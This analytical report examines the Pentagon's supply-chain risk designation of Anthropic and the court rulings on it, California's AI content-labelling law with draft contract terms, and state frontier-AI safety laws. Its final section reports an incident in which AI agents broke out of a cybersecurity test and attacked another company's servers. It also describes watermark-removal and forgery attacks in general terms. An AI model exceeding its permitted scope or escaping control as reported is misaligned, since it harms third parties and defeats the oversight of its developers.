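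Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting duty, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since designating the company a supply-chain risk implies that it endangers national security, while invoking the Act implies that it is essential.

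Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then published a post barring anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity" with the company. Anthropic received the formal notice on March 4. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here".

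### The two designations

The "supply-chain risk" label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to adversary governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Hegseth relied on two statutes with similar purposes but different wording, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 (Title 10) | Section 4713 (Title 41) |
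|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on defence purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | The same acts, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Technology covered | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
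| Notice to the company | None required by the statute before exclusion | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless the need is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25 |

Both statutes let officials exclude a supplier from certain government purchases, but neither gave Hegseth an obvious basis for forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude in its unrelated commercial work. Just Security argued that his statements went far beyond his authority. In the California case, the Justice Department retreated from his position. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, it told the court that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or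 even from using it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon system.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win on that claim by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

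The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this argument. Anthropic had kept the two restrictions for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk, and officials raised the idea of a designation only after the dispute had reached the press. In a four-page memo that contained the government's entire rationale, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

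The memo also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access or alter a model once the military has deployed it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, because they were still negotiating a contract with the company in March and discussing work on its Mythos model in April.

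She also held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to a hearing before the government acted, and that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. The government won on a few points, including a separation-of-powers claim against Trump's directive.

### The appeals court ruling

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation of Anthropic while the case was pending. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed possible financial harm to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The Pentagon reviewed the designation and upheld it in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

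The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. The majority began with Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. The majority said these facts together left the department uncertain whether Claude would work as needed.

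The majority held on the free speech question that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. It also held that the department had met the requirements of fair procedure by notifying the company promptly and letting it contest the decision afterwards.

Lin's account makes the incidents look less alarming, and nothing in it resembles sabotage. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation came from a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

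But the majority apparently did not think section 4713 required sabotage. If "any person" can create the risk and "manipulate" is read in its broad dictionary sense, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks could be covered without intending any harm. A counterargument is that "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously", which suggests that Congress had hostile acts in mind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary and argues that the legislative record supports a narrower reading.

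Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The appeals ruling did not overturn Lin's ruling because the cases concern different statutes. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin rejected the wider commercial boycott. The two courts' views of the motive are harder to reconcile, since Lin saw punishment for public criticism and the appeals court saw a failed negotiation.

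On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive", and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending when he wrote on November 20.

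### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement. The parts OpenAI published let the department use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it shared the objections to mass domestic surveillance and to AI directing autonomous weapons, but the published limits relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy. After criticism, OpenAI announced that it had added a term against intentionally using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Google and xAI also reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard.

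A contract term that matches existing law gives the Pentagon little to object to, since it has to obey the law anyway. But such a term does little to address Anthropic's concern that the law has gaps. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". His judgment deserves some caution because he was writing about his main competitor on the day he lost the Pentagon as a customer. OpenAI says it runs its models for the Pentagon in the cloud with its own safeguards. If so, it may have more technical control over a model in use than Anthropic ever had, even though its contract restricts the Pentagon less.

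### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters choose the President and Congress writes the laws of surveillance and war, while nobody elected Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the Pentagon and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Such control is also a practical problem, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company's permission. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could phone the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans.

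Anthropic's best argument is that a developer that has tested a model knows more than its customers about how the model fails. A customer's authority to use force doesn't make the model any better at identifying a target. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government. He claimed only the right not to supply a product for two purposes, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

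The reliability argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. More reliable models could remove the objection to autonomous weapons, and testing could show when they were reliable enough. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, but much of its case on surveillance was that the law is out of date. Critics can fairly reply that Congress should update the law, but until it does, a company has no obvious duty to help the government exploit the gaps in it.

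Both arguments allow the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and even Lin agreed that it could. The Pentagon has a weaker case for also keeping Anthropic out of other firms' defence work, because that requires a security risk and not merely an unacceptable contract. A contractor that builds Claude into a Pentagon system could bring the same uncertainty about refusals into that system, which gives the department a reason to restrict such subcontracts, but not a contractor's commercial work.

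### When a buyer treats a guardrail as a defect

In this dispute the Pentagon used the government's buying power to remove safeguards, whereas defence cybersecurity clauses had used it to add them. The D.C. Circuit counted restrictions built into a model as evidence that the product might fail. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the court's reasoning could apply to any of them. The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their legal position.

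The commercial pressure can exceed the legal effect. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions in the spring. In an estimate made for a lawsuit, the company said the full restrictions would cost it at least half of its Pentagon-related revenue and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A small supplier facing the same threat would probably give up its limits on use.

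Accepting the Pentagon's terms might not have protected Anthropic either. The government told Lin's court that Anthropic could secretly alter a model to reflect its moral views, whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that signing on February 27 would not have protected the company.

A vendor that wants to limit how its product is used should get the customer's agreement before the customer depends on the product. It should tie the limit to test results, so that both sides know what results would be enough to lift it. Any exceptions need a procedure that doesn't require a phone call in the middle of an operation. The vendor should also tell the buyer which refusals it has trained into the model and let the buyer test them, since part of the Pentagon's complaint was that it could not predict what Claude would do.

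Bargaining power matters more than drafting. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because other developers were willing to supply the Pentagon on its terms. Anthropic also had some leverage because the government wanted its best models. News reports cited in Lin's ruling said the Pentagon's National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, weeks after Hegseth declared the company a risk.

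## Content authentication: labelling laws and the contract terms they require

In California, a vendor can't contract out of labelling AI-made images. Since August 2, 2026, the state's AI Transparency Act has required companies with popular image, video or audio generators to put a hidden label in whatever those generators produce. The first version of the Act also required the companies to include a particular term in their licences and specified when they had to cancel a licence. California replaced that licensing rule on September 30, so contracts written to match it are already out of date.

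Content authentication means showing where a piece of content came from and whether AI made or changed it. Every method can fail, so a contract that requires labels has to allow for failures.

### How labels work and how they fail

Metadata is information that a file carries alongside its content, such as the date a photo was taken. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so the leading standard for recording where content came from adds a digital signature. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Consumers usually see it under the name Content Credentials.

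An image generator that follows the standard attaches a record called a manifest, which might include which model created the picture and when. The software adds a hash (a short code calculated from the file's data) to the manifest, then signs the manifest with a secret key. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature against a certificate that identifies the signer. If someone has altered even one pixel without signing a new manifest, the hashes won't match.

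A valid signature shows who signed the manifest and that nobody has changed it since, but the manifest could still be false. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer found a way to make the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. More often the manifest is lost, because a screenshot copies the pixels but not the metadata. Most genuine photos don't have a manifest either, so a missing one is little evidence that a photo is fake.

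A watermark is part of the content, so a screenshot doesn't automatically remove it. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) covers both overt watermarks, like the logos across stock photos, and covert ones. A generator can add a covert watermark by slightly changing the colours of many pixels, in a pattern that people don't notice but the developer's software can recognise. The pattern often survives compression and cropping.

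A watermark is much less likely to survive a deliberate attack, such as adding visual noise and having another AI model clean up the picture. In a contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, the winning team removed about 95% of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images. UnMarker, an attack that Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published in 2025, cut the detection rate of the most resistant scheme they tested to 43%. Attackers can also forge some watermarks. A politician photographed taking a bribe could have an AI company's watermark added to the photo and then dismiss the photo as a fake.

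In fingerprinting, the AI company stores a compact description of each picture's appearance, without changing the file, and later compares it with pictures found online. This can work after someone has removed the metadata and the watermark, but only for pictures in the database, and the company has to keep a record of what its users make. Unrelated pictures can also match. In 2021, researchers produced different images with the same fingerprint under NeuralHash, a system Apple designed to find child abuse images. NIST noted that there had been little research on fingerprinting the output of AI generators.

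Detectors look for statistical traces of AI in content that may have no label. They often do badly on material unlike their training examples. Nuria Chandra and colleagues built the Deepfake-Eval-2024 benchmark from fakes circulating online, and leading open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on it than on older benchmarks.

Even a good detector wrongly flags many images when most of them are genuine. Suppose 10% of a million uploaded images are AI-made, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the genuine ones. It will flag 90,000 AI-made images and 45,000 genuine ones, so a third of the images it flags will be genuine.

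NIST concluded that no single technique is a complete solution. It suggested pairing a robust covert watermark with signed metadata, because the watermark is more likely to survive and the metadata can hold more detail. It thought detectors that work without labels might suit trained analysts better than the general public.

### One image from generator to social media

Suppose a designer at a flood-relief charity generates a picture of a flooded street for a poster. The generator adds a C2PA manifest and a hidden watermark.

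| Step | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| The designer crops the picture in an editor that supports C2PA | The editor signs a new manifest that refers to the old one | Usually survives |
| A colleague retouches it in an editor without C2PA support | Disappears or no longer matches the file | Usually survives |
| The colleague sends it through a messaging app that compresses images | Usually disappears | Often survives |
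| A volunteer takes a screenshot and posts it on social media | Doesn't carry over to the new file | Often survives |
| The platform converts the upload to its own format | Platform may discard any that remains | Often survives, perhaps weakened |
| A stranger has another AI model redraw it | Disappears, unless the new model adds its own | Often disappears |

The charity didn't mean to deceive anyone, but people may now mistake its poster art for a news photo. If the watermark contains an identifier, a platform could use it to find a stored copy of the manifest and restore the label. But the platform has to check for the watermark first, and platforms have often ignored labels that were easier to find. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice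 in the description, where many people would miss it.

An intact label can also mislead. Someone could post a genuine, correctly signed photo of last year's flood and claim it shows this morning's. NIST warned that people may trust such a picture more because it has passed a technical check.

### Federal guidance and bills

Section 4.5 of Biden's 2023 order (Federal Register, 2023) could eventually have produced a federal contract rule on labelling. It gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on ways to authenticate, label and detect content, then another 180 days to develop guidance. The White House budget office, OMB, would then have had 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own official content. After that, the council that writes the government-wide purchasing regulations was to "consider amending" them to reflect the guidance.

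NIST published its report, AI 100-4, in November 2024, and Trump revoked the 2023 order two months later. If each office had taken all the time it was allowed, OMB's instructions would have been due in June 2025. OMB is not known to have issued them. It also withdrew a memo on buying AI, OMB (2024), that it had written partly under the 2023 order, and replaced it with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025).

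AI 100-4 remained available, like NIST's other AI guidance. A buyer can use it to decide what to ask a vendor for, but it is a survey of techniques, not a list of requirements like SP 800-171, the defence cybersecurity standard. It is also getting old. In 2024, NIST thought most of the approaches might be years away from widespread use on mobile devices.

Two other federal guidance documents are narrower, and neither requires companies to label anything. In January 2025, the National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada and Britain encouraged organisations to adopt Content Credentials. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan focused more on fake evidence in court, and recommended that NIST consider developing its deepfake evaluation programme into a formal guideline.

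The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The COPIED Act, a Senate bill reintroduced in April 2025, comes much closer to a labelling law. It would direct NIST to develop standards, require providers of AI tools to let users attach provenance information, and restrict the removal of that information. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could enforce it. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

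### What California requires

California passed the AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. *Assembly Bill No. 853* (California Legislature, 2025) postponed its start from January to August 2, 2026, and extended it to online platforms and the makers of cameras and other recording devices. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000, which rewrote AI providers' duties with immediate effect, and AB 2713, which revised platforms' duties before those duties began.

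| Company | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers | Add hidden labels and offer a free tool to read them | August 2, 2026; revised September 30, 2026 |
| Large online platforms | Find labels, show them to users and avoid knowingly removing them | January 1, 2027 |
| Sites that offer AI models for download | Avoid knowingly offering models that don't add the required labels | January 1, 2027 |
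| Makers of cameras, phones and audio recorders | Let users label what they record, and turn labels on by default | January 1, 2028, for new devices |

The original Act covered only AI systems with more than a million monthly users. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 removed that threshold, so a start-up with a few hundred users can now be a covered provider. The definition of a covered provider includes anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that the public can use in California. It is unclear whether a company that builds an app on someone else's model "produces" a system, but a cautious company would assume so. Systems that mainly serve as assistive technology for people with disabilities are exempt until 2029. SB 1000 also ended an exemption for services that provide only their own television,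 films or streaming, but kept it for video games.

The hidden label, which the Act calls a "latent disclosure", applies to images, video and audio but not text. The text of SB 1000, as reproduced by CalMatters (2026), lists what the label must convey: the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. A provider does not have to label "minor modifications" such as cropping, resizing or adjusting colour. This exception is practical but imperfect, because cropping a gun out of a photo can change the photo's meaning.

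The label must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" and work with widely recognised industry standards. No common method does both well. C2PA metadata follows a standard but is easy to remove, while a good watermark is harder to remove but holds less information. The Act lets a label give its information through a link to a permanent web page, so a provider could use a watermark containing a short identifier and attach C2PA metadata as well. The duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, and nobody yet knows how a court would judge feasibility. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* noted that the original statute did not name C2PA, and SB 1000 doesn't name it either.

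SB 942 had also required providers to offer users a visible label. SB 1000 dropped this requirement, and legislators said conflicting visible and hidden information harms trust. A hidden label doesn't help viewers who don't know to check for it, but the platform rules should partly solve that problem next year.

Providers must still offer a free public tool that reads their labels. SB 1000 renamed it from an "AI detection tool" to a "disclosure verification tool", which is more accurate because the tool only has to recognise content from the provider's own system. Someone with a suspicious picture might have to try several companies' tools, and a negative result from all of them wouldn't prove the picture was genuine. A provider can meet the requirement by directing users to a suitable third-party tool, so the industry could eventually share one.

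From January 2027, social networks, search engines, file-sharing sites and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users must check content for provenance data and tell users when a label shows that AI generated or substantially altered it. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) overstates the new protections when it describes them as "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark". The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) bars large platforms from knowingly stripping labels only if they can technically avoid doing so and the labels are compatible with a widely adopted standard. The ban doesn't cover an ordinary user who takes a screenshot.

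The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation for providers, platforms and device makers. A provider whose labels didn't work for 30 days could owe $150,000. Falsely claiming the assistive-technology exemption costs $50,000 a day. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for these penalties. SB 1000 ends any lawsuit filed under the old version if the conduct would be lawful under the new one.

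No known lawsuit challenges the labelling Act. xAI is fighting a separate California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data, and a district court refused to block that law, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. xAI has appealed. A win for xAI could encourage a challenge to the labelling Act, since both laws compel companies to disclose facts. The labelling Act might be easier to defend because it requires less information, none of which is likely to be a trade secret.

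Many US vendors must also follow Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to foreign companies that offer AI systems there. It requires machine-readable marks on synthetic images, video, audio and, unlike California's law, text, and it requires organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose them. Maxwell (2026) reports in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* that State Senator Josh Becker worked with EU lawmakers on the California legislation. The two sets of rules took effect on the same weekend. A vendor whose system was already on the European market may have extra time to comply.

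### From cancelling licences to fixing labels

Many businesses license image generators from the companies that built them. A licensee that can modify the system may be able to turn off its labels, so SB 942, the *California AI Transparency Act*, made the provider partly responsible. The provider had to "require by contract" that licensees keep the system able to add the hidden label. If it learned that a licensee had removed that ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours.

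Under this rule, a customer could not keep its licence by fixing the problem. If a newspaper group's engineers accidentally disabled the labels in an update and the provider found out at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the provider would have had to revoke the licence by 9 a.m. on Friday, even if the engineers had fixed the problem on Tuesday. Commercial contracts often give a customer 30 days to correct a breach. Unless the contract allowed the provider to revoke sooner, it might have had to break either the contract or the law.

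Under SB 1000, the provider must tell licensees about their legal obligations when it grants the licence. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorisation or send a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report which it did. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports that it did neither, the provider must inform the attorney general.

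In the newspaper example, the provider would have until Thursday morning to act. If it sent a notice then, the newspaper would have until the following Monday morning. Unlabelled pictures could circulate for a week after the provider discovered the problem, compared with four days under the old rule. But the new rule gives the newspaper a reason to repair the labels, and its readers and staff don't lose a service over an honest mistake.

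Both versions depend on what the provider knows, and SB 1000 explicitly does not require providers to monitor their licensees. As with the seven-day notice rule in the GSA clause, a provider that never checks may never have to act. But a duty to monitor would be hard to carry out for models that anyone can download, because the developer may not know who is using them.

Providers no longer have a statutory duty to put the labelling term in their contracts, but they have good reasons to keep one, because the Act doesn't give them a contractual right to inspect a customer's system or charge the customer for repairs. A contract signed in August or September 2026 may still require revocation within 96 hours, since a change in the statute doesn't automatically change a private agreement. The parties to such a contract should amend it.

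### A set of contract terms

The following draft terms are for a company that licenses an image, video or audio generator to a business customer. They would need adapting for text, other states' laws and the EU.

> The supplier will label every image, video and audio file that the system creates or materially alters. The labels will contain the information that applicable law requires and will follow the current C2PA specification or a successor that a recognised standards body adopts. The supplier will move to a new version within six months of its publication, unless the law requires an earlier date.

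Naming C2PA lets the customer test for compliance and avoids an argument over which "industry standard" applies. The words "or a successor" keep the contract from requiring an obsolete format. But an automatic update can also impose duties that nobody has examined, which is why the Pentagon froze the version of SP 800-171 that its contractors must follow in 2024. Six months gives both sides time to test the new version, and they can cover the cost of the change in a separate change-in-law clause. The phrase "materially alters" allows for California's exception for minor modifications.

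> The customer will not knowingly remove, falsify or disable the labels, or help anyone else do so. It will keep the system able to add them, and will require the same of anyone it gives access to the system. The supplier has told the customer about its obligations under the California AI Transparency Act, which are set out in an attached notice.

The second sentence keeps the useful part of SB 942's old contract term. Passing the duty on matters because the customer may hand the system to an advertising agency that has no contract with the supplier. The attached notice is evidence that the supplier gave the warning SB 1000 requires. Without the word "knowingly", an employee could put the customer in breach by sending a picture through an app that strips metadata.

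> The customer may crop, resize, compress, convert or otherwise edit content. If the customer's editing tools support the agreed standard, the customer will keep that support turned on. The customer may remove personal information from a label as long as it keeps the information the law requires.

A strict ban on altering labels could make ordinary picture editing a breach. Under this term, the customer must use a function it already has but doesn't have to replace all its software. California's list of minor modifications is a useful guide to routine edits, but it determines when a provider must add a label, not whether a customer may remove one. The exception for personal information would let a newspaper protect a photographer whose name or location could put them in danger.

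> The supplier will let the customer check labels through a website and an automated connection, at no extra charge, during the contract and for three years afterwards. It will not keep the files the customer submits or use them for any other purpose.

California's Act already requires providers to offer a free tool for checking content, but lets them set reasonable limits on access for security reasons. A publisher that checks thousands of pictures a day needs its supplier to promise that those limits won't stop its work. It also needs access after the contract ends, since someone may challenge an old picture years later. The Act restricts what providers do with personal information from the tool, but an unreleased advertisement may be confidential even if it contains none. If the supplier relies on a third party's tool, it should get the same promises from that company.

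> Each party will tell the other within 24 hours of learning that the system has stopped adding labels correctly. If the customer's changes caused the failure, the customer will fix the system or stop using it within 96 hours of the supplier's notice, and report which it did. The supplier may suspend the affected functions if the customer does neither. If the supplier caused the failure, it will identify the affected files where possible and help the customer relabel them.

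The 96-hour period matches SB 1000, so the customer doesn't have to follow two timetables. The suspension is limited to the affected functions so that a fault in image labels needn't shut down a customer's text service, although the supplier must still be free to do more if the law requires it. SB 1000's notice procedure covers only changes that a licensee makes, but a supplier's own update could also break the labels. Without prompt notice, the customer might publish hundreds of unlabelled pictures.

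> The supplier will use labels designed to survive ordinary handling, and will test them each year against the edits listed in an attached schedule. The supplier does not promise that nobody can remove or forge a label, that other companies will preserve or display it, or that unlabelled content was made without AI. This term does not reduce the supplier's duties under the law.

After the watermark-removal results of 2024 and 2025, no careful supplier should guarantee that its labels are permanent. The contract can still assure the customer of quality by setting a test. For example, the parties might agree that the supplier must recover labels from at least 950 of 1,000 sample images after compression and moderate cropping. The right figure depends on how the customer uses the pictures, and an election office might reasonably ask for a higher one than a furniture shop. The supplier's advertising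 has to match the contract, because a company that sells "tamper-proof" labels but disclaims that promise in the small print risks a deception case.

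## State laws on frontier developers and the attempt to override them

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. New York's RAISE Act will do much the same from January 2027, and Illinois passed a third law of this kind in July 2026. The Trump administration wants a single national policy in place of state AI laws, but it has not overridden any of these three laws.

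### Three laws with the same core

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), it would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, keep the ability to shut them down and undergo annual outside audits. SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, relies mostly on disclosure.

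New York's law also became milder. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected to broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. The amended act, which she signed on March 27, 2026, omits the ban and copies most of California's definitions.

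The table compares AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois entries on whistleblowers and penalties come from the version of the bill that the state Senate passed.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois |
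|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Same, but must describe methods "in detail" | Same as California |
| Report at or before release | Basic facts from all frontier developers; large ones add summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
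| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
| Outside audit | None required | None required | Annual |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff responsible for the risk of serious incidents | None in the act | Similar to California |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
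| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; a new financial-services office handles reports and registration | Attorney general; the emergency management agency handles reports and registration |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

All three laws deal with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The laws don't cover everyday harms such as bias or bad medical advice.

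Computing power is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is, because better training methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. California's Department of Technology must therefore advise the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after, on whether to change the definitions.

Under New York's law, large developers must register with the new office and pay its running costs. The office can consider further reporting requirements when it writes regulations, so the law could expand without another vote.

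Illinois goes furthest on outside audits. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. It must have access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days. The White House accord leaves several of these points open, including the auditor's independence and publication of the report.

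### How a company's own document becomes enforceable

According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks but "does not prescribe any particular standards." A developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside testers, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company.

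The developer must then "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons before the model is released. If the developer skips the test to meet a launch date, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, even though no law requires anyone else to run that test. Before SB 53, a regulator would probably have had to show that the promise had deceived consumers or investors.

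Careful companies have a reason to promise less in their frameworks, because a vague commitment such as "We will consider outside testing where appropriate" is very hard to break. A vague framework may still look bad to customers and journalists who can compare it with a competitor's. A developer can also withdraw a promise without official approval, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change.

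The release reports help outsiders check the promises. In them, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details but must generally explain why. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

The penalties are small for these companies. A million dollars is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large", and the biggest developers earn many times that. The civil penalty applies only to large developers. A start-up that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if it doesn't.

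An insider may be the only person who knows that a company has ignored its framework. California's SB 53 protects employees who report such a violation, but only if their jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. A software engineer without those duties who found the same evidence would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

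### SB 53 in its first year

There are no official incident figures yet. California's Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing anonymized annual summaries in 2027, but individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. California's attorney general is not known to have brought a case under SB 53.

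California's first AI safety law did not cover the best-known incident of the year. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to break into another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. About 700 AI agents took part, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by Mission Local. At a legislative hearing on August 10, a state emergency official said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

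The definition of a "critical safety incident" explains why. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone is hurt, and a cyberattack counts only if it causes harm on a catastrophic scale. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their 72-hour deadline would have made no difference.

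OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that Newsom should have signed the earlier one.

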